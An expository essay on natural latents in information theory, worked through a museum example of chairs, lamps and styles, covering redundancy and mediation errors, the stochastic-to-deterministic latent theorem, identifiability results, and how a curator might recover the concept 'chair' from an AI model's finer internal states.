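The left side is the total redundancy error minus the mediation error. The mutual information on the right is fixed by the data, so each extra bit of entropy in the latent raises this difference by one bit. At best, the mediation error falls by one bit and the total redundancy error doesn't change. At worst, the total redundancy error rises by more than one bit and the mediation error also rises. Both can be zero only if the latent's entropy equals the mutual information.

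The argument about ranges applies only to the best latent at each entropy. The table compares several latents over all three traces of the exact example:

| Latent | Entropy | Mediation error | Largest redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Style only | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Kind | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Kind, plus style for chairs only | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
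| Kind and style | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Kind, style and an unrelated coin toss | 3 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Style has the same entropy as kind, but its mediation and redundancy errors are both larger. Adding style to kind raises redundancy error by one bit for each bit of mediation error it removes, and the whole increase comes from the record of use. Adding the coin toss raises redundancy error by a further bit without reducing mediation error.

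A badly chosen addition can also make both errors worse. For example, adding the "matched" or "mixed" label for frames and seats to kind created 1 bit of dependence. It also raises the redundancy error by 1 bit for each trace, because neither trace alone gives any information about the label. A rise in redundancy error is therefore not evidence that a component has explained anything.

Researchers in cryptography had already studied a similar trade-off. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (2012) describes a "region of tension" for two variables and shows how to read both kinds of common information from it. One edge of the region gives the lowest mediation error possible without any redundancy error, which is I(X1; X2) − C_GK(X1; X2). In the noisy example this is 0.32 bits, the same mediation error that kind has as the latent. Any latent with a lower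 mediation error than kind must therefore be harder to read from at least one trace.

### What style costs in the noisy example

Adding style to the latent removes all 0.32 bits of mediation error. But the photograph and the catalogue entry each show the wrong style 10% of the time, so someone who has seen only one of them still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the true style. The record of use doesn't show style at all, so it leaves the full 1 bit.

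For the photograph and the catalogue entry, an exact mediator leaves at most 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the pair (K, S), by the theorem that a mediator determines every redund. All of this uncertainty is about style, because kind is an exact redund. Style has only 1 bit of entropy to begin with, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about it.

If the modeller adds up the errors for the two traces, the total is 0.32 bits for kind and 0.94 for the composite, so kind alone is closer to a natural latent by that measure. Adding the true style would lower the total only if each trace got the style wrong less than about 5% of the time. The total weights the errors equally, but a modeller who cares mainly about prediction might reasonably give mediation more weight. Still, the example shows that a composite can pass every test of independence and be a worse natural latent than the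 kind it was meant to repair.

### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

Counting all of the 0.47 bits may seem unfair. Someone who had seen both traces would still have 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the true style, because both traces are sometimes wrong. No one could learn those 0.26 bits from the record, so they can't cause disagreement about what the traces contain.

A weaker definition leaves it out. It measures the redundancy error as how much the other traces would still tell someone about the latent after seeing one of them. For two traces, this is

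I(Λ; X2 | X1) and I(Λ; X1 | X2)

In the noisy example it is 0.47 − 0.26 = 0.21 bits for each trace. Wentworth and Lorell call latents that satisfy mediation and this weaker condition "stochastic" natural latents. They call them "deterministic" if they meet the condition used so far, that each trace determines the latent.

The weaker definition guarantees less uniqueness. A modeller can attach an unrelated coin toss to a stochastic natural latent without increasing any of its errors, and nobody else could recover the result of the toss. Two stochastic natural latents contain nearly the same information about the traces, but neither has to be a function of the other.

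It would therefore help to know that a good deterministic natural latent exists wherever a good stochastic one does. This is easy to show when there are no errors. The values of the two traces then fall into separate blocks, and the traces are independent inside each block. The block label is a deterministic natural latent, and any stochastic one is the label plus noise.

The approximate version turned out to be very hard. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 prize for a solution. In August they published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, in which they concluded that the deterministic errors need be no more than about nine times the stochastic ones.

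The proof depended on an intermediate result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. It starts with a latent about which two traces give nearly the same information. The modeller replaces this latent with a new one, drawn at random from the old latent's distribution given only one of the traces. The other trace should then give almost as much information about the new latent as the trace used for the draw.

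Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in this step in October 2025. The proof used an approximation to the Kullback–Leibler divergence that works when the ratio between two probabilities is close to 1. It tried to reach that case by scaling down the probabilities and their differences together, but this leaves the ratio unchanged. Gillen and Harwood also found counterexamples, including a family in which the new error can be any number of times larger than the original errors. By the end of the month, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) provided a replacement step with a different measure of error, but this didn't restore the original theorem.

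In August 2026 Lorell proved the theorem a different way, with AI models writing a proof that the Lean proof checker verified. For any two traces with finitely many values, some function of the traces has deterministic errors that add up to at most C times the total stochastic errors of any latent. The first proof had C = 1,771, and other contributors soon reduced C to 96. Another proof covers any number of traces, with a bound that depends on that number.

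The theorem settles the question in principle, but it isn't yet much use for furniture. With C = 96, a guarantee of 0.1 bits requires a latent whose stochastic errors total about 0.001 bits. In the noisy example they total 0.42 bits, so the guarantee is about 40 bits, whereas kind alone already achieves 0.32 bits. Numerical searches suggest that the true constant is close to 2. If so, errors totaling 0.05 bits would be enough to guarantee 0.1 bits, which seems achievable with very good traces.

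### Bundling traces

The most direct way to reduce the redundancy error is to put more evidence about style into each trace. Suppose the photograph becomes a set of three photographs and the catalogue entry a set of three descriptions, each showing the wrong style 10% of the time, with all six errors independent:

| Looks at style per trace | Dependence left by kind | Redundancy error with style added | Bound from the theorem |
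|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 0.75 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 5 | 0.92 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.09 bits |

With three looks, the theorem guarantees that most of the information about style carries over to any other exact mediator. Adding style now also lowers the total error, from 0.75 to 0.28 bits. Kind alone has a higher error than before because richer traces agree about style more often, which leaves more agreement for kind to explain.

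The calculation is manageable because it depends only on how many looks indicate Art Deco, not on their order. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that reducing each trace to a sufficient statistic, which keeps everything relevant to the other trace, changes neither kind of common information. A modeller working with real photographs can therefore ignore background details that have no connection with the catalogue entry.

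Bundling traces also typically gives better guarantees when there are many of them, because Wentworth and Lorell's proven error bounds get worse as the number of traces increases.

But the guarantee then applies only to people who have the whole bundle. Someone with one photograph still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the style, however many photographs the museum owns. The labeling errors must also be independent across photographs. If one viewer labels all three photographs and repeats the first answer each time, the three labels provide no more information than one. More photographs also might not help with a chair that falls between two styles.

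Bundling can also hide the problem. If the modeller puts the photograph and the catalogue entry into one bundle and leaves the record of use as the other, kind becomes an exact natural latent, even in the noisy version. This happens because style's only effect is now inside a bundle, where nobody tests for dependence. The modeller should choose the bundles before looking at the results and be able to say why someone would normally see those traces together.

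### Requiring redundancy over fewer traces

A modeller could also stop requiring every trace to reveal every component. The record of use is unlikely to show style, so exempting it seems reasonable. In the exact example, (K, S) then passes, because the photograph and the catalogue entry both reveal it and it mediates between all three traces. The theorem still applies, since it needs only two traces that reveal the latent. The drawback is that someone with only the record of use can recover the kind but not the composite.

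A more systematic version of the check requires any group containing all but one of the traces to reveal the latent. The bias of a die passes this version when the traces are single rolls, since any 999 out of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate. In the exact example, (K, S) also passes, because any two of the three traces include the photograph or the catalogue entry. Using this version makes much less difference in the noisy example, where the photograph and the record of use together still contain only one observation of style, so the error for that pair is 0.47 bits.

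Exemptions make the test easier to pass, and too many would make it meaningless. If only the catalogue entry has to reveal the maker, then anything the cataloguer writes down passes, including the inventory number. We can use the theorem to draw conclusions about whether other people's latents contain a component only if at least two separate sources reveal that component. For maker, these might be a stamp under the seat and an invoice.

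### Different latents for different traces

The modeller can instead give up on a single latent for the whole record. In the exact example, every pair of traces has its own natural latent:

| Pair of traces | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| Photograph and catalogue entry | Kind and style |
| Photograph and record of use | Kind |
| Catalogue entry and record of use | Kind |

Kind is still an exact natural latent for the last two pairs in the noisy version, because the record of use doesn't depend on style. The composite's redundancy errors affect only the pair that needs style. This fits how people use these words. Someone deciding where to sit needs to know that an object is a chair, and someone checking a catalogue entry against a photograph may need to know that it is Art Deco.

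The disadvantage is that no single variable explains everything. Two people must agree on which traces they are discussing before they can use the theorem to show that they mean the same thing. The number of latents also grows quickly, since 20 traces have over a million subsets. Many of these will have their own latent, such as a batch of glaze that shows up in only two measurements. Mediation and redundancy don't determine which latents are worth naming. A sensible rule is to prefer latents that hold across many objects and many kinds of trace. This favours kind over style and style over a batch of glaze, though a restorer trying to match a broken tile might still care most about the glaze.

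## Checking whether another modeller would reach the same latent

A latent that each trace reveals is valuable mainly because other people will have it too. Suppose Alice and Bob each build a composite latent for the same archive. Bob might group the objects so differently that nobody could work out Alice's groups from his. Or they might have the same groups but different components, because Alice describes each group by kind and style and Bob describes it some other way. The natural latent conditions apply to the groups but not to the components.

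### When every other mediator contains the composite

Wentworth and Lorell prove that a mediator Λ between X1 and X2 is a function of every other mediator exactly when it is natural. If Λ is natural, it is a redund, and every mediator determines every redund. Conversely, if Λ is a function of every other mediator, it is a function of X1 and of X2, since both are trivially mediators, and this is the redundancy condition.

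If a composite mediates but isn't redundant, at least one rival mediator does not contain it, and the proof shows how to find one. In the noisy chair-and-lamp example, Bob can use the photograph as his latent, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's style.

With three or more traces, each trivial rival is the full record with one trace left out, so Alice's composite only has to be readable from each of these groups.

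Bob's rival latent can also be as simple as Alice's. He could use the two-class latent described earlier, which puts 39% of chairs in a class of their own, and Dana could use its mirror image:

| Modeller | Classes of chair | Chance that each trace indicates Art Deco |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Art Deco (50%), mid-century (50%) | 90%, 10% |
| Bob | Unmistakable Art Deco (39%), everything else (61%) | 100%, 18% |
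| Dana | Unmistakable mid-century (39%), everything else (61%) | 0%, 82% |

All three predict that both traces will indicate Art Deco for 41% of chairs and mid-century for another 41%, and that the traces will disagree for the rest. In each version, the traces are independent within a class. No amount of data from these two traces could show who is right. If Bob's classes contain no information beyond the traces, knowing his class for a chair still leaves about 0.46 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

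Exact agreement on a latent is harder for measurements such as height and weight. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates the best case for two normally distributed measurements. With a correlation of 0.9, they share about 1.2 bits, but if a latent makes them independent, the second measurement still adds at least 0.46 bits on average about the latent once the first is known. Allowing some dependence to remain reduces the larger of the two errors, the remaining dependence and the information added by the second measurement, to about 0.18 bits, and no informative latent gets both below that. The post concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept. This seems too strong for kind, which a photograph and a catalogue entry can each establish, but about right for anything that varies continuously.

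### What a third trace adds

Alice, Bob and Dana could settle their disagreement with a third trace that shows style. Suppose an appraiser also reads the style correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. All three traces would then indicate Art Deco for 36.5% of chairs, as Alice's classes predict. Bob's classes predict 39.4% if the new trace behaves like the other two. He can adjust his percentages, but no pair of classes other than Alice's will fit.

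This is a case of a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977. For each of three traces, write out a table with one row per class, giving the probabilities of the trace's values in that class. The table's Kruskal rank, I, is the largest number such that any I of its rows are linearly independent. If there are r classes and

I1 + I2 + I3 ≥ 2r + 2

then the joint distribution of the traces determines the size of every class and every row of the tables, apart from the order of the classes. With two styles and three binary traces that respond to style, each rank is 2, and 6 is just enough.

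Allman, Matias and Rhodes extended this in 2009 to larger sets of traces by grouping them into three bundles. For r classes and binary traces, 2⌈log2 r⌉ + 1 traces are enough for almost all parameter values, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Four styles of chair need 5 traces. The 1,200 unrestricted cells discussed earlier would need 23, slightly more than the 20 in that archive. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so 20 might still be enough.

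"Almost all" excludes some cases that matter for composites. If a record of use is the same for Art Deco and mid-century chairs, its matrix has two identical rows, so its Kruskal rank is only 1. It's safer to apply the theorem within each kind and count only the traces that show style.

These results are weaker than naturality. They compare Alice only with modellers who use the same number of classes and whose traces are exactly independent within each class. If Bob uses four classes, he can take the photograph and the appraiser's reading together as a mediator, and Alice's style is not a function of that pair. The theorems also don't determine which class each chair belongs to, only what the classes are like. If two of a chair's three readings are Art Deco and the third is mid-century, Alice and another modeller with the same classes will both give it only a 90% chance of being Art Deco.

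### One variable or several

Suppose Alice and Bob now have the same groups. Alice calls them Art Deco chairs, mid-century chairs, Art Deco lamps and mid-century lamps, and Bob calls them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both latents have the same entropy, mediation error and redundancy errors. Natural latents are unique only up to relabelling, so a tuple is equivalent to one flat variable with a value for each combination.

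Bob could try to recover Alice's components by arranging his four groups in a two-by-two grid. There are three ways to do it. Two of them use components nobody wants, such as one that puts Art Deco chairs with mid-century lamps and mid-century chairs with Art Deco lamps. If the order of the rows and columns doesn't matter, the number of ways to arrange ab groups in an a-by-b grid is

(ab)! / (a! b!)

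with half as many when a = b, because swapping the axes then gives the same grid. Six groups fit a two-by-three grid in 60 ways. For the 1,200 cells of kind, style, era and maker, the number of arrangements has more than 3,000 digits.

Bob can pick the wrong grid if he assumes that the components are independent, because styles are rarely equally common in every kind. The assumption works if 60% of objects are chairs and 70% of both chairs and lamps are Art Deco. The four groups then contain 42%, 18%, 28% and 12% of the objects, and only the right grid makes its two components independent. But if 70% of chairs and only 30% of lamps are Art Deco, the groups contain the same four percentages in a different order. Bob would then match the more common style of chair with the more common style of lamp, and confidently put Art Deco chairs and mid-century lamps in the same "style".

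Another approach is to find the kinds first. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) describes a customer and a bartender who have to agree on what counts as the same drink. If the drinks divide into sets, each with its own natural latent, and drinks in different sets share no information, then the division is unique. Modellers can find it by linking every two drinks that share information and grouping those connected by a chain of links. Furniture does not meet this condition because chairs and lamps share styles. A chrome chair and a chrome lamp would be linked, so every kind that comes in chrome would join the same set. The post allows for shared background knowledge, so holding style fixed first could separate the kinds, but only for modellers who already agree about style.

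### Matching styles across kinds

Even if museum labels settle the kind of every object, the styles remain a problem. Alice and Bob can agree that chairs come in two styles and lamps come in two styles without agreeing on which style of chair goes with which style of lamp. Nothing within either kind says that the Art Deco chair and the Art Deco lamp have something in common. With k kinds and s styles in each, the number of possible matchings is

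(s!)^(k − 1)

because the modeller can fix the order of the styles in one kind and reorder them freely in the others. Two kinds and two styles leave 2 matchings. Five kinds and four styles leave 24⁴ = 331,776.

Wentworth and Lorell met the same problem with colour. Any small part of a red marker shows that the marker is red, and the same is true of a red car, so each has its own natural latent. They wanted to know what makes the two rednesses instances of one thing. *Interoperable High Level Structures* (2024) frames this as a question about adjectives, which apply to many kinds of object, and suggests two approaches.

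One approach mixes the objects together. Let P1 be the distribution of the traces for chairs and P2 the distribution for lamps, and combine them in proportions α1 and α2:

P[X] = α1 P1[X] + α2 P2[X]

The latent is a fixed rule that assigns a value, or probabilities of values, to each possible record X. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proves that if the latent is approximately natural over a mixture of chairs and lamps, and stays so when the proportions change, then it is approximately natural for each kind separately. This is obvious if the latent's errors stay small for every mixture, because the possible mixtures include all chairs and all lamps.

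The more useful version requires only that small changes in the proportions have no first-order effect on the errors. Under that condition, each error ε of the mixture is at least the weighted average of the corresponding errors for the separate kinds. None of these can be negative, so for kind j

εj ≤ ε / αj

This bound holds for the redundancy errors even without the condition on small changes, but it holds for the mediation error only with that condition. If half of the objects are lamps, a mixture error of 0.01 bits limits the error for lamps alone to 0.02 bits. If only 1% are lamps, the limit is 1 bit, which guarantees nothing about a choice between two styles. A modeller should therefore mix the kinds in roughly equal numbers, even if the museum owns few lamps.

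Whether this picks the right matching depends on the traces. Suppose Alice reduces the photograph and the catalogue entry to style words alone. A rule applied to "Art Deco" then has to give the same answer for a chair and a lamp, so it can't swap the styles of the lamps. But the traces in the chair-and-lamp example also show the kind. Kind with the true style is natural for every mixture, and so is kind with the lamp styles swapped, because each is a relabelling of the other. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which matching is right.

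So the argument depends mostly on the assumption that chairs and lamps already have comparable features. *Interoperable High Level Structures* states this assumption openly, and the assumption is reasonable for colour, since the same camera can measure colour on any object. It is harder to justify for a style, which may appear as bent steel in a chair and as a stepped base in a lamp. The post also leaves open whether a latent for an adjective should be natural before or after the noun is known.

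Comparable features can help even when they are only clues. Suppose a collection has these proportions of chrome:

| Kind | First style | Second style |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 70% | 20% |
| Lamp | 80% | 30% |

Moving from the second style to the first raises the log-odds of chrome by 2.23 for both chairs and lamps. A model with only main effects, in which style has the same effect on every kind, fits this matching perfectly. It can't fit the other matching, where the effect would be positive for chairs and negative for lamps. But relying on a single material could mislead, because the same method would choose the wrong matching if chrome were typical of Art Deco chairs and mid-century lamps. The matching would be more convincing if several materials and the dates all supported it.

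### Components that affect different traces

Condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, separates latents according to which traces they affect. *Research Directions in Condensation* gives the example of several biased dice, where each die's bias is a latent that affects its own set of observations. In the exact chair-and-lamp example, kind affects all three traces, while style affects only the photograph and the catalogue entry.

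In a perfect condensation, each trace determines every latent that affects it, among other conditions. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains what two modellers share if each has a perfect condensation of the same traces. For any set of those traces, the latents that affect every trace in the set, taken together, contain the same information in both models.

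For all three traces, the only such latent is kind, so Alice and Bob must agree on kind. For the photograph and the catalogue entry, the collection is kind and style together. The theorem doesn't guarantee agreement on style by itself, and Bob can still swap the lamps' styles. Condensation therefore reduces the three possible grids to the two matchings.

A fourth trace that shows style but not kind would identify the true matching. This might be a small sample of the finish, if one style always used chrome and the other always used varnish. Under the true matching, the finish depends only on style. If Bob swaps the styles of the lamps, his style alone no longer predicts the finish, and he needs a more complex structure in which kind affects it too.

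Kivva and colleagues (2021) recover several hidden variables with a related method that counts groups. If every combination of values occurs, the number of groups a set of traces can distinguish equals the product of the number of values each hidden variable affecting them can take. The record of use and the finish sample each distinguish two groups, and the photograph distinguishes four. With enough counts like these, a modeller can work out how many hidden variables there are, how many values each has and which traces each affects. Recovering the variables themselves requires further conditions. One is that the traces one variable affects must not all be among those another affects. Style breaks this condition in the original example, but adding the finish sample satisfies it.

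Counting groups is less reliable with real makers because they specialise. Ten makers and five kinds should give 50 groups, but if each maker produces only one kind, there are only 10, one per maker. The counts then don't show that kind is a separate variable. Specialising by era has the same effect. If a firm made only steel chairs, and only in the 1930s, you can tell the kind, material and decade from its stamp, as well as the maker. Some combinations are also impossible for every maker, such as a typewriter from the Baroque period.

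Style, era and maker may also affect the same traces, since all three can show up in both the photograph and the catalogue entry. Condensation merges latents that affect exactly the same traces into one. To separate them, Alice needs traces that fewer of them affect, such as a stamp for the maker and a dated invoice for the era. She also needs firms that made several kinds over several decades. A firm that kept making chairs and lamps while fashions changed is much more useful than ten specialists, because its products show which features changed with style and which stayed with the maker.

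Neural networks have a continuous version of this problem. Ziyin and Chuang show that two deep linear networks, a simple type of network, will learn the same representation from different data, even if they differ in width and depth, but only up to a rotation. If one network had separate axes for kind and style, each axis of the second could be a blend of the two, so the networks can agree on the whole representation without agreeing on its components. Even this agreement depends on a particular training method, and the proof suggests at least six ways it can fail.

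### Pairs of objects that share one component

Another way to isolate a component is to collect pairs of objects that share it and differ in everything else. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) analysed this approach for AI models trained on pairs of related images. They call whatever stays the same within a pair "content" and whatever can change "style". Training on such pairs recovers the content, up to a relabelling of its values, under assumptions that include a smooth, reversible relation between the latents and the images.

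The choice of pairs determines which component the model finds. "Content" is what the paired items share, and "style" is what differs between them, whether or not that is a furniture style such as Art Deco. If Alice pairs chairs of different furniture styles, furniture style differs and kind is the content. If she pairs a chair with a lamp of the same furniture style, that style is the content.

Old photographs of furnished rooms could supply pairs of the second type. Using them resembles the other approach in *Interoperable High Level Structures*, which looks for features of different objects that share a single natural latent. If chairs and lamps in the same room have the same style 80% of the time, 20 rooms would usually be enough to make the matching clear. With five kinds and four styles, Alice can match each of the other four kinds to chairs separately. She makes four choices, each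 among 24 matchings, which is much easier than one choice among 331,776.

Two assumptions need checking. The first, that people furnish rooms in matching styles more often than in clashing ones, seems safe for most people. The second, that the objects in a pair differ in maker and era, is much less safe. A chair and a lamp from the same showroom may share a manufacturer, a year and a chrome supplier, and Alice's "style" would then include all three. Rooms furnished over many years from several shops would be better evidence.

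### When the modellers predict slightly different things

The guarantees so far assume that Alice and Bob give the traces exactly the same probabilities. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that these guarantees can fail badly when the probabilities differ. Let X1 and X2 each be a million bits long. Under one hypothesis, X2 is an exact copy of X1, so the natural latent is the whole million bits. Under the other, they are independent, so it is empty.

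An archive that records the kind and style of 500,000 objects, at 2 bits per object, would produce traces of 1 million bits. X1 is the full set of photographs and X2 is the full catalogue. Alice is nearly certain that the catalogue describes these photographs, but assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the possibility that it belongs to an unrelated collection. Bob considers the same two hypotheses, with the probabilities reversed.

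The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. For Alice, X1 is a natural latent with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the empty latent is natural with an error of the same size. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits about the traces, while Bob's contains none. This rules out a general theorem that two modellers have similar natural latents whenever their predictions are within a few dozen bits of each other.

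*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects this with the fragility of Gács and Körner's common information. Approximate natural latents are robust to a little noise, but not to two modellers disagreeing about whether the noise or the shared information is the normal case.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proposes three remedies. One is to measure closeness differently, since a divergence of 50 bits may be a poor definition of "slightly different". But much of the research programme's other mathematics relies on this measure. Another is to assume a single true distribution and ask both modellers for latents that are natural under it.

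The remaining proposal is to choose the latent more carefully. In the example, Alice and Bob can each build a latent by redrawing every trace from its distribution given the others. Their latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the traces. A later addition to the post proves a similar bound for any two distributions, though the bound weakens as the number of traces grows.

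*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* avoids probabilities by replacing entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. A latent is a string that shortens the description of the objects. To be natural, it must be part of a nearly shortest description of all the objects together and of a nearly shortest description of each one. If two modellers find such strings for the same objects, a short program can turn either string into the other. According to *Interoperable High Level Structures*, this version doesn't seem to have an equivalent of the tiny-mixtures problem.

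It assumes that both modellers have the same data and background knowledge, so it removes the disagreement instead of tolerating it. No program can compute the shortest description in general, so a museum would also have to rely on an approximation.

Some readers of the tiny-mixtures post doubted that anything needed fixing. One pointed out that a short paper with a decisive experiment can change how researchers think about the whole brain, so small updates should be able to change concepts. Another compared such a change to a phase change, but would be happier if such points were rare. Someone also suggested that a realistic modeller would keep a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis. Alice and Bob would then have the same two latents and differ only in which they expected to use.

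That seems the best reply for the museum, because Alice and Bob can easily test their hypotheses. If the catalogue is unrelated, an entry has a 1 in 4 chance of matching the photograph's kind and style by luck, so each match gives 2 bits of evidence. After 25 matches in a row, Bob would think the catalogue was as likely to be the right one as not. A single mismatch would convince Alice that it wasn't.

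## Recovering the human concept from a finer AI latent

Alice and Bob were trying to describe furniture in a way someone else could use, but an AI trained to predict a museum's photographs and catalogue entries has no such aim. It may have one state for "1930s tubular steel chair by Thonet" and another for a similar chair by a rival firm, but no single state for "chair". A curator who wants to ask this AI about chairs needs to know whether its latent contains the concept and, if so, how to find it.

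### What a good predictor must contain

If every trace reveals the kind, the AI's latent must contain it, because any mediator determines any redund. Suppose the AI's latent leaves 0.05 bits of dependence between the photograph and the catalogue entry, and each of these leaves 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the kind. Someone who knows the AI's state then has at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.09 bits of uncertainty left. The error rate of the best guess is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so that person could name the kind correctly at least 95.5% of the time.

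Knowing the human concept isn't enough to recover the AI's latent state. If the AI divides chairs equally among the 120 combinations of 6 styles, 5 eras and 4 makers, someone who knows only that an object is a chair still has log2 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of uncertainty about that state.

Recovering a kind also avoids much of the trouble that different predictions caused for Alice and Bob. The curator doesn't need to share the AI's view of how often steel chairs date from the 1930s. All the curator has to supply is a rule f for reading the kind from a photograph, K = f(X1). The photograph then settles K by definition, and the bound becomes

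H(K | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(K | X2)

with both terms on the right calculated from the AI's own probabilities. A curator who is hopeless at dating furniture can therefore still recover "chair" from an AI that is very good at it.

The guarantee covers only what both traces show. A buyer may care most about whether a chair is comfortable, or whether it is a real Breuer rather than a careful copy. If the photograph doesn't show these things, an AI could model the photograph and the catalogue entry perfectly without having any state that encodes them.

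### Counting the possible mergers

To recover the kind, someone has to merge the AI's states into the right groups. The number of ways to sort n states into groups is the Bell number B(n), which starts from B(0) = 1 and follows the rule

B(n + 1) = Σk C(n, k) B(k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the other n states stay out of the last state's group, and B(k) is the number of ways to sort those k states into groups. Four states can be merged in 15 ways, and twelve in 4,213,597.

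Knowing how many kinds there are reduces the number of possible groupings, but often not by enough. There are 2,047 ways to sort twelve states into exactly two groups. The number of ways to sort the 1,200 cells of kind, style, era and maker into five kinds has 837 digits.

The theorem guarantees that at least one of these mergers is close to the human kind, but it doesn't identify which one. Predictive accuracy can't identify it either, because the AI predicts the traces equally well however anyone later groups its states.

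### When the traces pick out the kind

Redundancy can do much of the choosing. In the exact chair-and-lamp example, every one of the 15 mergers is a redund over the photograph and the catalogue entry, which both show kind and style. The record of use, which shows only the kind, rules out nearly all of them:

| Merger of the four states | Number of ways | Largest redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one group | 1 | 0 bits |
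| Chairs in one group, lamps in the other | 1 | 0 bits |
| One state alone, the other three together | 4 | 0.5 bits |
| One kind merged, the other still split by style | 2 | 0.5 bits |
| All others, including grouping by style | 7 | 1 bit |

Only two mergers remain, and one of them carries no information. The errors in the table are the same in the noisy version. Choosing the most detailed merger with an error below, say, 0.1 bits therefore recovers the kind without any labelled objects.

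This works because one trace, the record of use, distinguishes kinds but not styles. A less detailed trace would merge some kinds too. Suppose an AI has twelve states, one for each of four styles of chair, stool and lamp. If the record of use distinguishes all three kinds, only 5 of the 4,213,597 ways to merge the states remain, and the most detailed groups them by kind. But if the record shows only whether people sat on the object or switched it on, 2 remain, and the more detailed one groups chairs and stools together as seats.

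Psychologists have evidence that limited information, such as an object's outline, can still indicate its everyday kind. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues argued in 1976 that people prefer to name things at a "basic level", using words like "chair" rather than "furniture" or "rocking chair". The researchers also traced the outlines of objects from photographs of standard size and orientation, as *The Expertise of Perception* (Tanaka and Philibert, 2022) describes. Outlines overlapped a great deal within a basic-level category, such as dogs, but hardly at all within a broad one, such as animals. The outlines of narrower categories, such as breeds of dog, also overlapped with one another, so an outline is much better at showing that something is a dog than which breed it is.

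A glimpse has a similar effect. In a 1984 experiment by Jolicoeur and colleagues, people saw pictures of common birds, dogs, cars and boats for either 75 milliseconds or a full second. With the short exposure, they were slower and less accurate at naming a specific type, such as "collie". Outlines and glimpses are therefore good traces to add for removing style and maker while keeping the kind. They won't work for every artifact, since violas and violins have nearly the same outline when scaled to the same size.

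### When someone has to supply labels

If every available trace is rich, redundancy removes nothing, so a curator has to tell the AI which states are chairs. The curator can label one object from each state instead of testing mergers one at a time, so twelve states need only twelve labels.

Choosing the objects well greatly reduces the number of labels needed. If the curator labels objects at random and the twelve states are equally common, it takes about 37 labels on average to cover every state. With 1,200 equally common states it takes about 9,200, and more if some states are rare. An AI that stored kind as a separate component would need only one label for each kind, but the definition of a natural latent doesn't require this, as Bob's grids showed.

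Children need far fewer examples and can learn to use a word like "dog" after seeing a handful of dogs. Five yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 32 candidate concepts, so the child must already have a short list of plausible ones, presumably from having learned about animals, heads and legs. Similarly, if an AI had used redundancy to narrow down its mergers, a few labels could settle whether the curator meant "chair" or "seat".

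Labels can also pick out the wrong concept without anyone noticing. A commenter in an online discussion of natural latents pointed out that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is actually bad" is one too. A learned model may contain both, and any number of mixtures of the two, so someone looking for "good" has to separate it from the rest.

For furniture, the equivalent is separating "is a chair" from "looks like a chair". The curator's examples will usually be chairs that look like chairs and lamps that don't. This leaves two states unlabelled: chairs that don't look like chairs, and things that look like chairs but aren't, such as a sculpture nobody could sit on. Each could go either way, so four concepts fit the labels perfectly:

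- It is a chair.
- It looks like a chair.
- It is a chair and looks like one.
- It is a chair or looks like one.

One sculpture that looks like a chair and one chair disguised as a boulder would settle the matter, provided that they are labelled correctly. A curator working from photographs may label the sculpture a chair and the disguised chair a boulder, which would teach the AI the wrong concept. The curator needs other evidence, such as the record of use.

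The commenter suspected that further training tends to favour whichever version of a concept a network represents more strongly. They expected the problem to be easy for a concept like "diamond" and much harder for one like "human values". "Chair" is surely closer to "diamond", because people can test a doubtful chair by sitting on it, but no comparable test would expose every action that only seems good.

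### Experts already use finer concepts

A furniture dealer might not find the AI's latent strange. Dealers routinely talk about makers and models, so the AI's concepts may suit them even if they are too fine for a visitor.

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested how expertise changes naming. They recruited 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience, and showed them four pictures of dogs and four of birds mixed in with 78 other objects. The experts had to name each picture as quickly as possible. Each group served as novices for the other group's animals:

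| Pictures | Specific name, such as "robin" | Basic name, such as "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Own field, all experts | 57% | 43% |
| Own field, bird experts | 74% | 26% |
| Own field, dog experts | 40% | 60% |
| Other field, all experts | 21% | 76% |

The other 3% were pictures whose specific name the person didn't know. So when bird experts called a beagle a "dog", they usually knew the word "beagle" and had the finer concept, but preferred the coarser one.

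The two groups probably differ because birdwatchers spend their time identifying species, while dog experts tend to train, groom and breed one or two breeds. Only one of the 12 dog experts had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures. The percentages are rough, with four pictures per person in each field, but the gap is large. It suggests that there is no single "expert level" for an AI to match. A dealer in Thonet chairs and an auctioneer of general household goods are both experts but may well want different levels of detail.

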